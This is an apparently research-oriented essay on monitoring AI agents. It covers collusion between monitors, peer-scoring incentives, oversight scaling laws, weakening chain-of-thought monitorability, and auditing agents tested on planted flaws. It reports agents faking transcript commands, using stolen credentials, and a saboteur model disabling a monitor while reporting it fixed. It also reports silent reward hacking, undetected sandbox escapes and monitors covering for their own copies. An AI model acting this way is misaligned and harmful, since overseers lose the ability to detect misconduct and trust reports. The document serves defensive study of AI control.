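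The channel that matters most is hard to restrict, though. To find out that the fraud check is off, the monitor has to read the builder's code and preferably its transcript, and the builder writes both. A one-way channel prevents the two from negotiating, but the builder can still include something meant to influence the monitor. Reducing the transcript to a yes or no would prevent that, but it would also remove most of the evidence.

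Two copies of the same model might be able to collude without exchanging messages. Khullar and colleagues mention an older hypothesis that a misaligned monitor could recognise another copy's work and choose not to report it. Each copy could predict the other's choice by considering what it would do itself. Limiting communication wouldn't prevent this, so Krier's call for a mixture of models matters here too. A different model is less likely to have the same hidden aim, even if it makes many of the same unintentional mistakes.

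Krier also notes that governments break up cartels by sparing a member that reports the others. Even if all the members would gain from keeping quiet, each has a reason to report first. The equivalent for monitors would be a reward that makes honest reporting their best option even when nobody can check the report directly.

### Scoring monitors against one another

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) shows mathematically how such a reward could work. In its method, called peer scoring, the designer scores each agent's report by how well it predicts the other agent's report. The method relies on what one agent has seen being evidence of what the other has seen.

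Their two-agent example can be recast as code review. Suppose half of all changes are bad, and exactly one of two monitors notices the fault in each bad change. Neither finds fault with a good change. Each monitor privately prefers to approve everything, while the company wants to approve a change only if neither monitor has actually found a fault.

A monitor that finds a fault knows that the other has found nothing. A monitor that finds nothing should believe there is a 2/3 chance that the other has found nothing too, and a 1/3 chance that it has found a fault. The designer works out which of these beliefs fits the monitor's report, and calculates

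score = 2 × (probability given to the other's actual report) − (sum of the squared probabilities).

This gives four possible scores:

| Monitor's report | Other monitor reports "fine" | Other monitor reports "fault" |
|---|---|---|
| "Fine" | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| "Fault" | 1 | −1 |

If the other monitor is honest, a monitor that has found a fault scores 1 by reporting it and 7/9 by hiding it. A monitor that has found nothing has an expected score of 5/9 for an honest report and 1/3 for a false alarm. Honesty is better by 2/9 in both cases. A separate part of the reward cancels each monitor's private preference for approving changes. In more general cases, the designer can multiply the scores until the advantage of honesty outweighs anything a monitor would gain by lying.

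The proof assumes that the designer knows what each type of agent believes about the others, and that agents that should give different reports have different beliefs. It also assumes that the agents respond to the reward, which can be as large as the designer likes and includes an unlimited penalty for disobedience. Bergemann and colleagues call the result a benchmark. A company would find it hard to meet these conditions with a model whose aims it does not know.

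The result also shows only that honesty is each agent's best choice when the others are honest. Suppose that both monitors in the example agree to report "fine" whatever they find. Each then scores 7/9 every time. Honest monitors find nothing three quarters of the time and a fault one quarter of the time, so they average

(3/4 × 5/9) + (1/4 × 1) = 2/3,

which is less than 7/9. The monitors would therefore both gain from this agreement if they kept to it. But either could raise its score to 1 by breaking the agreement and reporting a fault, so the scoring gives each a reason to betray the other, much as Krier's cartel rule does. That might deter two monitors with separate aims. It would be less likely to deter two copies that cared about their combined score or could rely on each other to make the same choice.

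A related method has some experimental support. Bergemann and colleagues cite work by Qiu, Carroll and Allen, who used peer scores to choose training examples for language models. This recovered most of the accuracy the models had lost when the researchers trained them to deceive. The method doesn't require the designer to know each agent's beliefs, because another model estimates how well one answer predicts another. The researchers tested it for truthful answers, but not against monitors trying to collude.

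### Should the newest model watch itself?

Some of the agents that OpenAI's March monitor covered ran on the same model as the monitor. After OpenAI described the monitor, one reader publicly asked whether a model that had really started scheming would simply decide not to report itself. The reader added that people monitor an AI because they don't trust it.

An OpenAI researcher who worked on the monitor agreed that this was a concern and said the company needed to watch for collusion and measure it. But on balance the researcher still favoured using the most powerful models as the main monitors. OpenAI also checks every run several times with different monitors, including older models. The researcher added that most of the misconduct OpenAI sees comes from an obsession with completing the task, or appearing to.

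If that description is right, the objection is weaker for present models. An agent that will do almost anything to finish its task has no obvious reason to protect another agent, and when its task is to find misconduct, the same eagerness should make it more likely to raise alarms. The objection is much stronger if all copies of a model share a lasting aim. A more capable monitor might then be better at both recognising misconduct and covering it up.

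Older models provide some protection if the aim first appeared in the newest model's training. But they may miss more misconduct than newer models, so they are more useful as additional monitors than as replacements. Another participant in the discussion warned that developers often train small, cheap models on the output of large ones, and that the small models might inherit the large model's misalignment. A company therefore needs to know when and how its second monitor was trained.

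The company can also look for favouritism by comparing the two monitors' verdicts. Suppose an older monitor flags 100 bad runs by the newest model and 100 equally serious ones by a different model, and people confirm them all. If the newest model, acting as monitor, passes 30 of its own runs but only 10 of the other model's, it is probably going easier on itself. The company could not tell from this comparison whether the cause was leniency or a shared aim, and it would miss any misconduct that the older monitor also missed.

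## Can monitors keep up with builders that are more capable?

A company that uses an older model as a monitor needs to know how far the monitor can fall behind the builder agent and still be useful. The main reason for optimism is that checking work is often easier than producing it.

### When checking is easier than producing

Mathematical proofs are the clearest case of work that a less capable monitor can check. Finding a proof can take years, but a simple program can check one that nobody at the company could have written. A failing test is nearly as conclusive. If a double click on the refund page sends two payments, the page is faulty, however capable its builder is.

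In both cases there is something definite to show, either a complete proof or a second payment. Approving a change is harder, because the monitor has to judge that the change has no serious fault anywhere. Suppose the builder redesigns the payment system across 200 files, and one early decision causes trouble only when two services restart at the same time. To find that flaw, the monitor may have to work through most of the reasoning behind the design, which could take almost as much skill as producing the design.

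Some work has no decisive test. The 2025 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experiments. Someone who doesn't understand the science can't tell whether the report is correct or how to improve it. Research judgement is also hard to check, because the code for an experiment can run perfectly while the experiment measures the wrong thing.

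Krier replies that a weaker monitor only needs to verify narrow parts of the work. In a payment system, one monitor could confirm that the fraud check is on, and another could confirm that the refund equals the amount paid. Neither would need to be able to design such a system.

*Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza et al., 2026) tested something similar on AI safety research. People do poorly on its benchmark, in which some of the research code contains subtle, deliberate flaws. Having AI models debate whether the code was sound gave little or no improvement over a single AI judge. Assigning many agents to each look for one specific kind of flaw raised the AUC by about 0.09, but this was within the noise. Narrow checks may help with research, but the evidence so far is weak.

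Narrow checks also miss faults that appear only when parts run together. Suppose one piece of code refunds the full price to the customer's bank account, and another restores the balance of any gift card used for a cancelled purchase. Each piece does what its specification requires, but together they refund the gift card portion twice. Someone has to identify the combination before it can be checked, and a more capable builder will probably produce combinations that a weaker monitor fails to identify.

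### Rating monitors and builders

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how a monitor's chances change as the builder pulls ahead. Scalable oversight means using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. In each of their games, one model plays a monitor and another plays an opponent that tries to get past it. They had many pairs of models play and turned the results into Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the monitor's rating is *M* and the builder's is *B*, the monitor's chance of winning is

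1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *M*)/400)).

A monitor with the same rating as the builder has a 50% chance of success. That falls to 24% if the monitor is 200 points behind and to 9% if it is 400 points behind.

Each model has separate ratings as a monitor and as a builder in each game, because it may be better at one role than the other. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with a rating of general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once the model plays perfectly. Results from a simple counting game roughly fit this pattern.

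They then used four games that resemble oversight:

| Game | What the monitor has to do | What happened as models became more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers talk and vote to identify one hidden killer among them | Both sides improved, monitors faster |
| Debate | A judge chooses between two models that argue for opposite answers | On most question sets judges improved, while debaters did not |
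| Backdoor Code | Find malicious behaviour hidden in a short program | Both sides improved, builders faster |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company, in a story told by a third model | Monitors improved, while builders barely changed |

The code game most resembles the payment company's situation, and its trend is the least favourable to monitors. But more capable builders did better mainly because more of their malicious programs worked. Working malicious programs from stronger models were no more likely to fool the monitor than those from weaker models. Engels and colleagues caution that real attacks can span many files, while the attacks in their game were often obvious to people.

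They recommend designing oversight so that the monitor starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than the builder does. The payment company could follow this advice by requiring the builder to make small changes with a stated purpose, which a monitor can check more easily than a redesign of 200 files.

### Chains of monitors

A company might also handle a large capability gap in steps. A trusted model helps to align a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted monitor for an even stronger one. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but the method works only if every step succeeds.

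Suppose monitors and builders both gain one point of game rating for each point of general ability. Let *D* be the gap in general ability between the first monitor and the final builder, *A* the monitor's advantage over a builder of equal general ability, and *n* the number of steps. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is then

[1 / (1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *A*)/400))]^*n*.

With a gap of 800 points and a monitor's advantage of 400, this gives:

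| Steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are much better than one, but eight are worse than four because each added step is another chance to fail. If the monitor has no advantage at equal ability, a chain doesn't help. One step succeeds 1.0% of the time, and two steps succeed 0.8%.

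Engels and colleagues used their full model to estimate success rates in the four games, assuming a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of steps for each game. The rates were 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code, 9.4% for Wargames and 51.7% for Debate. The Debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. The rates fall further as the gap grows.

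These figures depend on the researchers' assumption that the straight lines fitted to the tested models continue for stronger ones. This matters a lot for the code game, where even the strongest builders tested won only about half the time against the weakest monitors, so the 10% estimate probably describes builders beyond the tested range. Chatbot Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of ability, and the builders misbehaved because their instructions told them to. The formula also multiplies the chances for each step as if they were unrelated, although capable models tend to make similar mistakes.

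A chain also requires alignment. The formula assumes a builder is trustworthy once the monitor below it has succeeded, so an unnoticed failure puts a badly aligned model in charge of the next step. The risk of at least one failure grows with each round. If each round has an independent 10% chance of failure, the chance of getting through seven rounds without one is 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

### Yudkowsky and Irving on scalable oversight

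*Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a 90-minute debate on scalable oversight at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. The speakers were Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of superintelligent AI, and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution and formerly of UK AISI. They began by stating beliefs that the other might reject, and the listener raised a hand to show how strongly he disagreed.

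Yudkowsky's first belief was that current human institutions, or anything close to them, cannot achieve superalignment, which means aligning AI far more capable than people, and Irving raised a hand high.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025), which Irving co-authored, proposes that debate could solve part of the problem. Two AI systems argue against each other, and a judge rewards the more convincing one. The judge doesn't have to find a flaw unaided, because the opposing debater has a reason to point it out. A weaker judge may therefore be able to supervise stronger debaters, much as Krier hopes that weaker monitors can verify narrow parts.

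According to Hilton and colleagues, debate would need three additions to solve outer alignment, which means giving a model a training signal that rewards what people actually want:

- Developers need a guarantee that the models explore enough during training to find the good arguments, instead of holding back.
- Researchers need a solution to obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing a flaw that even an honest opponent can't locate at reasonable cost.
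- People need to supply good judgements for the debates to build on.

The second condition raises the same problem as the 200-file design. If neither debater can find the flaw, the debate gives the judge no evidence of it.

In another exchange, Yudkowsky asked how anyone could justifiably trust an AI to report honest, good ideas about alignment. The worry is that if graders can't recognise a bad idea, training on their grades will reward bad ideas that look good. One reply is to train models mostly on tasks whose solutions people can verify, and to use scalable oversight for the rest. This works only if the honesty and skill a model learns on verifiable tasks carry over to the other tasks.

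The main question is therefore whether people can meet conditions like Hilton and colleagues' before they have to rely on the method. Irving sees these as research problems worth working on. If Yudkowsky is right about human institutions, a plan that needs all of them solved in time is unlikely to succeed. The experiments don't settle this. Judges improved faster than debaters in Engels and colleagues' games, but debate barely helped in Yudelson and colleagues' test on research code.

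Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, takes a position between the two. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview by Patel (2026), he expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, and he hopes that AI systems will work out a solution. People would then have to check those systems' alignment research, the kind of work that proved hard to check in the benchmark.

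### Builders that write down less

A monitor can also fall behind because the builder leaves it less to read. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked this in UK AISI's tests of new models and found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

One such property is a model's need to write out its reasoning. A person who can do long division mentally leaves no record of the steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The best result from earlier models was about 6 minutes.

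The test used only mathematics, so it doesn't show that Astra can silently plan 40 minutes' worth of misconduct. But a monitor that relies on the chain of thought is safest when the builder can't do the task without writing out its reasoning. As builders become able to do more without writing, fewer tasks will meet that condition.

UK AISI also asked models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were told to do this, the results don't show how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

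In another test, UK AISI measured how well a monitor that sees only actions detects escapes from a weak simulated sandbox. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards turned off, was told to escape and refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models. These undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

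In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models reasoned better without writing out their steps when their initial training had made them better at predicting text. Some changes to model architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over what they write in their chain of thought. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

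If they are right, the problem is hard to avoid, because better text prediction is one of the main ways developers improve models. A developer would have to give up some capability or find another way to keep its models readable.

The outlook was better only eight months earlier, in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over their written reasoning. But Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro already had strong control, which nobody knew because the relevant benchmark did not exist when Google released the model. A monitor can therefore become less useful before anyone has a test that would show it.

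*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) treats the link between greater control of this kind and lower monitorability as an open question. It cites research in which some kinds of control, such as the ability to start sentences in a required way, predicted whether a model would obscure its reasoning after training on documents about monitoring. The ability to change upper and lower case did not predict this. A model can therefore be good at following instructions about style without being good at hiding a plan.

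Developers also use the chain of thought to judge whether their models are aligned. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from September 2026, notes that OpenAI gets key evidence of Astra's alignment from monitoring its reasoning. If that reasoning becomes less informative, OpenAI loses both some protection against a badly aligned model and some evidence that the model is well aligned.

### Training a builder against its monitor

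Developers can make the problem worse by penalising a builder whenever a monitor flags it. Suppose a builder earns 1 point for passing a test. Honest work passes 40% of the time, and cheating always passes. The monitor flags 5% of honest runs, 90% of runs in which the builder describes its cheating, and 30% of runs in which it cheats silently. The average rewards are:

| What the builder does | No penalty | Penalty of 1 point | Penalty of 3 points |
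|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1.00 | 0.10 | −1.70 |
| Cheats silently | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Without a penalty, the builder has no reason to hide its cheating. A penalty of 1 point makes silent cheating the best option, so training pushes the builder towards it.

A penalty of 3 points makes honesty the best option, but only while the monitor catches 30% of silent cheating. If the builder finds a method that the monitor flags only 10% of the time, cheating earns 0.70 again. If the monitor flags the new method no more often than honest work, no penalty is large enough to make honesty the best option. Training against a monitor can therefore make a builder honest only if the monitor also recognises the harder-to-detect ways to cheat that the builder is likely to find.

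Google saw something like this when it accidentally applied a shortcut-taking penalty to a model's written reasoning. According to the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. But signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

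If the signs of hacking are a fair guide to the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

A monitor that relied on the model's own account would have found about 10% fewer hacks, even though the total rose by about a quarter. Silent hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

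A little accidental pressure on chains of thought may do less damage. OpenAI found that it had mistakenly graded the chains of thought of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during reinforcement learning. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out harder-to-measure effects and expects that enough of this pressure would reduce monitorability. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have added.

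Developers may also be able to restore monitorability after a model has lost it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to keep as much information as possible about its output in its chain of thought. The method restored much of the monitorability that models had lost for several reasons, including direct pressure from a monitor. It also helped monitors predict the behaviour of models that hadn't lost monitorability, on three safety benchmarks. If the payment company's builder were trained this way, it would have to explain in its chain of thought why the refund page became faster, which should make it harder to leave out the disabled fraud check.

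The penalty in Google's accident rewarded silence, while this method rewards reasoning that reveals what the model will do. But a model that learns to be open on training tasks may not be open on unfamiliar ones. *Loss of Oversight* (2026), a UK AISI report, describes this as a fundamental challenge for methods that train models to be more forthcoming. Most of these methods are at an early stage, but many of the experts consulted for the report thought that, with enough effort, the methods could become a central part of oversight as models have less need to write out their reasoning.

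## How can anyone tell whether the monitors work?

If a monitor raises no alarms, the builders may be behaving well, or the monitor may be missing everything they do wrong. The payment company could have a second monitor check the first one's verdicts, but it would then need a way to check the second, and so on without end. To stop this regress, the company needs evidence that doesn't depend on trusting another model.

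### Where the checking can stop

People can check a monitor by reading a sample of its cases, which works well for alarms. In the earlier example of 100,000 runs, reading 500 of the 5,465 alarms gave a fair estimate of how many were real. Measuring what the monitor missed takes much more reading. In that example, the monitor passed 94,535 runs, and the company doesn't know that 10 of them were bad. If its staff read *n* randomly chosen passed runs and find no misconduct, they can be 95% confident only that the share of bad runs among all passed runs is below about 3/*n*.

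After 500 clean runs, this limit is 0.6%, which allows for up to 567 missed cases. Since the monitor caught 490, its catch rate could be anywhere from 46% to almost 100%. To show that it is at least 90%, the staff would have to read about 5,250 passed runs without finding any misconduct. At ten minutes a run, that would take one person about 22 weeks, and the result would hold only if that person recognised every case of misconduct in those runs.

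Ordinary software can check some things about a monitor without any judgement, such as whether it ran on every change and whether anyone edited its instructions. Software can also take over part of the monitor's job. *Tether* (2026) presents a policy engine, a program that applies written rules to an agent's actions and keeps track of what the agent has already done. A machine-checked proof covers how the engine applies the rules, so the company has to trust the proof checker instead of a model's opinion. The company still has to write the right rules, because a proof cannot supply them.

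A monitor can also keep running but fail to detect misconduct. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sabotage Anthropic and then, in a simulated task, asked it to repair a monitoring service that kept crashing. The model replaced the service's lists of suspicious patterns with empty ones and reported that the service was fixed. Checking only whether the service was running would have found nothing wrong, but a planted case of misconduct would have exposed the problem at once because the service would have let it through.

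Planted cases are the easiest way to estimate a monitor's catch rate, but they remove the need for a further check on the monitor only for cases like the ones someone thought to plant. The remaining option is to bring in outside evaluators, who use the same methods as the company and face the same difficulties but have less reason to want a reassuring answer.

### An investigation that relied on AI

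The best-documented attempt to check agents' conduct from outside is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their evidence included about 1,300 transcripts with chains of thought, many of them several million tokens long. At an illustrative average of two million tokens each, one person reading at an ordinary speed would need more than 50 working years to read them all.

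The researchers therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, many of which directed agents of their own. They had Sol go through all the transcripts twelve times, looking for a different kind of behaviour each time, such as deceiving people or tampering with records. For each stretch of text, Sol listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, went back to the transcripts and wrote up conclusions. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. OpenAI also raised the researchers' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

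This still left the researchers with too much to read. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often left out the most important findings. For three of the twelve searches, the researchers didn't have time to read and use much of the final analysis.

The researchers did catch some errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, which nobody noticed for some time, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception overlooked agents that had faked the commands shown in their transcripts. A later search found faked commands in at least 96 transcripts but still missed some cases the researchers knew about. METR expects other errors remain. Its researchers think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors they found, but no human team could have finished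 the work in the time available.

Sol also tended to adopt the view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with an innocent-sounding description. Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The researchers asked another Sol agent to review the case, and its answer was even less accurate. It said the account might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents had approved the change. Both opinions came from the same model, so the same bias could affect both.

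METR could not rule out the worse possibility that Sol had lied in its analysis. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on Sol, so the researchers were using the model to investigate conduct it had taken part in. They also worried that reading so many transcripts of agents working together might make Sol more inclined to collude. They noticed no specific lie but were not confident they would have detected one.

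A monitor that reads transcripts also depends on them being accurate, and the agents had faked some commands in roughly 7% of them. The researchers looked for subtle fakes but found only small, obvious tests of the technique. A good enough fake, however, would be undetectable. A company can reduce this risk by recording actions on a system that the builder can't reach.

### What the investigators could verify

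The researchers' strongest check tested whether they had the right transcripts. OpenAI had first given them about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers drew 100 random messages that agents had posted to one another and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 attack messages and concluded that the first set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. An investigation based on those transcripts would have missed most of that activity, however good its monitors were.

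OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, selected by a simple search for every agent that had used the main message board. In a new sample of 100 messages, an analysis agent traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and linked six more to an agent in the set. METR concluded that agents in the set wrote well over 95% of the messages. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because one unlinked message in 100 is compatible with a true share of about 95%.

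An AI agent did this tracing too, but its answers are much easier to trust than its account of an agent's motives. When it names the author of a message, it points to a specific line in a transcript, which anyone with access can check. A company that wants to rely on AI analysis could ask for as many findings as possible in this form. For the refund page, an engineer can verify in a minute that "the builder disabled the fraud check in this file at this step", but not that "the builder generally respected the rules".

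The agreement with OpenAI also limited what the researchers could establish. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers were free to say publicly whether they thought anything important was missing, and they said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it. They could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had shut off its own researchers' access to that model too.

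### Testing auditors on planted flaws

A monitor is itself a model, so a company can examine it before relying on it. In an alignment audit, auditors investigate a model's character by questioning it, putting it in tempting situations and sometimes inspecting its internals or training data. AI agents can do much of this work, and researchers test these agents on models in which they have planted a flaw.

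Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three auditing agents:

| Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find the secret goal of one altered model | Succeeded in 13% of attempts alone, 42% when many copies pooled their findings |
| Evaluator | Build a test for a behaviour that researchers describe | 88% of its tests distinguished altered models from unaltered ones |
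| Red-teamer | Hold hundreds of conversations to find any worrying behaviour | Exposed 7 of 10 altered models |

Running many copies of the investigator helped because each one often fixed on an early guess. Ten independent attempts with a 13% chance each would include at least one success 75% of the time, but someone still has to recognise which of the ten answers is right. The red-teamer's score also depended on people, because a person had to review the many possibly worrying transcripts it produced. Anthropic developed the investigator using the same model it was later tested on, so the 42% may not hold for other models.

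Treutlein and colleagues examined how much the human reviewer matters. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. An auditing agent then generated about 2,100 transcripts, using the same settings as in Anthropic's real audits. A researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to review the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly, with more than 97% confidence for each of the three saboteurs.

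Without the researcher, the agent's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three. The agent had almost always described the sabotage correctly in its notes on individual transcripts, but this got lost when it summarised thousands of them. Averages also hide rare events. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 9 for misconduct and the rest score 3, the average is 3.06, barely above a harmless model's 3. The researcher found the sabotage by opening the transcripts with the highest scores. The payment company should likewise review the worst cases its monitor finds and not rely on a weekly average.

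These saboteurs made no attempt to hide, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. But the harmless versions misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Treutlein and colleagues think the agent would have succeeded alone if the comparison models had behaved as well as the released one. The most notable misconduct by a harmless version was a clearly false report it gave while acting as a monitor.

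*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and harder test, with 56 altered models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country. The researchers also trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked. An auditing agent questions a model and then submits up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An agent that could only chat with the models had the right answer among its guesses about 37% of the time, and the best tools raised this to just over 50%.

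The most useful tools had another model write a wide variety of prompts for the model under audit. One altered model gave glowing feedback to Anthropic's researchers but behaved normally with everyone else, so ordinary conversation did not reveal this behavior. One of the tools asked the altered model to write the kind of message a user might send, and it wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic. When the agent sent those messages back, the model gave glowing feedback.

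Giving an auditing agent a good tool often did not help, though. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each tool without the agent and found that the output often contained enough evidence to identify the flaw, yet the agent with that tool did no better. Some agents tried the tool five or ten times and went back to chatting with the model. Others followed false leads, or saw the hidden behaviour and took it for an unimportant habit. A company that tests the parts of a monitoring system separately could therefore overestimate how well the whole system works.

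### From planted flaws to natural ones

An auditor that finds most planted flaws may still miss natural ones. *AuditBench* has some of the best evidence for this, because the researchers planted the same 14 behaviours in different ways. Some models learned a behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents that described it. The models trained on documents were much easier to audit. Before they were trained not to confess, they admitted the behaviour on about 51% of prompts, compared with 9% for the models trained on conversations. The agents also did better against models given a weaker form of the training not to confess.

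The auditor's score depends heavily on how the flaw got into the model, even when the flaw is the same. Natural flaws usually get in differently from planted ones, for example when a model rewarded for passing tests learns to cheat. Nobody knows whether natural flaws are easier or harder to find.

The tests are also easier than real audits in other ways. Every model in *AuditBench* has something wrong with it, and the agent gets ten guesses, so the success rate doesn't account for false accusations against harmless models. A real model might also notice an audit and behave well until it ends, which these models weren't trained to do.

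The same problem affects tests of monitors that read transcripts. In UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of planted cases, depending on how the testers generated them. If the payment company can tolerate 2 bad merges in 100, it could accept almost any builder at the 0.2% miss rate, but at 23% it could accept only a builder that makes at most about 9 bad changes per 100.

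A company therefore learns more from a failed test than from a passed one. It can't rely on a monitor that misses planted misconduct cruder than anything a real builder would try, but a perfect score shows only that the monitor can handle the cases in the test. The most useful cases to add are real ones that came to light in some other way, such as through a customer's complaint, because nobody designed them with the monitor in mind.

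### What a developer should be able to show

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. He and monika_j propose that evaluators work inside AI developers, and they set out six claims about monitoring that a developer should be able to support and the evaluators would try to confirm or refute. The claims concern only whether people would find out about an agent that got around its monitors and whether the developer would disclose the incident appropriately, not sandboxes or other means of limiting damage. The claims about coverage, capability and trust bear most directly on the monitors.

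Coverage means monitors are running everywhere the developer uses its agents internally. To show this, a developer would need an inventory of every place agents run, and logs showing that a monitor received the transcripts from each. A published percentage is not enough, because the unmonitored fraction may be the most dangerous. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives coverage as an example of what outsiders can't learn by testing a finished model, since it depends on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

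Capability means that the monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment, in which an agent operates inside the company but outside its control. The obvious way to test this is with planted cases, but they have to go through the whole system. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the research organisation GovAI, criticises Anthropic for publishing how often its monitors flag planted transcripts but not how many of those get past the later filters and reach a person. It also questions how much OpenAI's comparison with employees' reports can show.

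The difference can be large. Suppose the payment company's monitor covers 90% of runs, flags 80% of the misconduct in them, and passes its alarms to a filter that keeps 75% of the real ones. Reviewers then recognise 70% of what they see. The share of misconduct that someone acts on is

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.70 ≈ 38%.

A company could truthfully advertise the 80% while missing most of the misconduct. GovAI therefore asks developers to report several of these figures separately: how much output they monitor in each kind of deployment, how many planted cases reach human review, and how many of those the reviewers escalate. It also asks them to report the delay between an attack and its detection, and to plant attacks that resemble what a real model might do. The last request is the hardest to meet, for the reasons that apply to planted flaws in general.

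Of the three claims, trust has the weakest available evidence, and METR could not establish it for Sol. High catch rates on planted cases would not settle it, because a monitor disposed to protect a builder could still perform well on anything that looked like a test. A developer could also audit the monitor, compare its verdicts on work by its own model and by other models, and add a second monitor of a different origin. But Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether a company's model can faithfully audit another model from the same company, and they still list this as an open question.

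Whether incidents are disclosed appropriately depends on the company's conduct, not the model's. An evaluator could compare the company's internal record of alarms with the incidents it made public, but would need access to both.

Apollo Research and OpenAI are now trying part of this. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Among other things, they will examine whether models subvert their own alignment or the controls on them during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI has agreed that they can publicly explain the conditions and limits on their work. Without that explanation, readers of an outside assessment can't tell whether evaluators found no problem or had no opportunity to look.

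Four months is short for a system that changes as often as OpenAI's did between March and October. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that such assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, and lists monitoring internal agents among the areas to cover first. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings barely influence a developer's decisions.

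### Paying the checker

A developer often owns both the builder and the monitor, and a real alarm can embarrass the developer or delay its product. The staff who run the monitors may be sincere, but the company decides how much computing power the monitors get, how high to set the threshold for an alarm, and what happens after one. Setting the threshold slightly too high saves money every day, and the misconduct it lets through may never be discovered.

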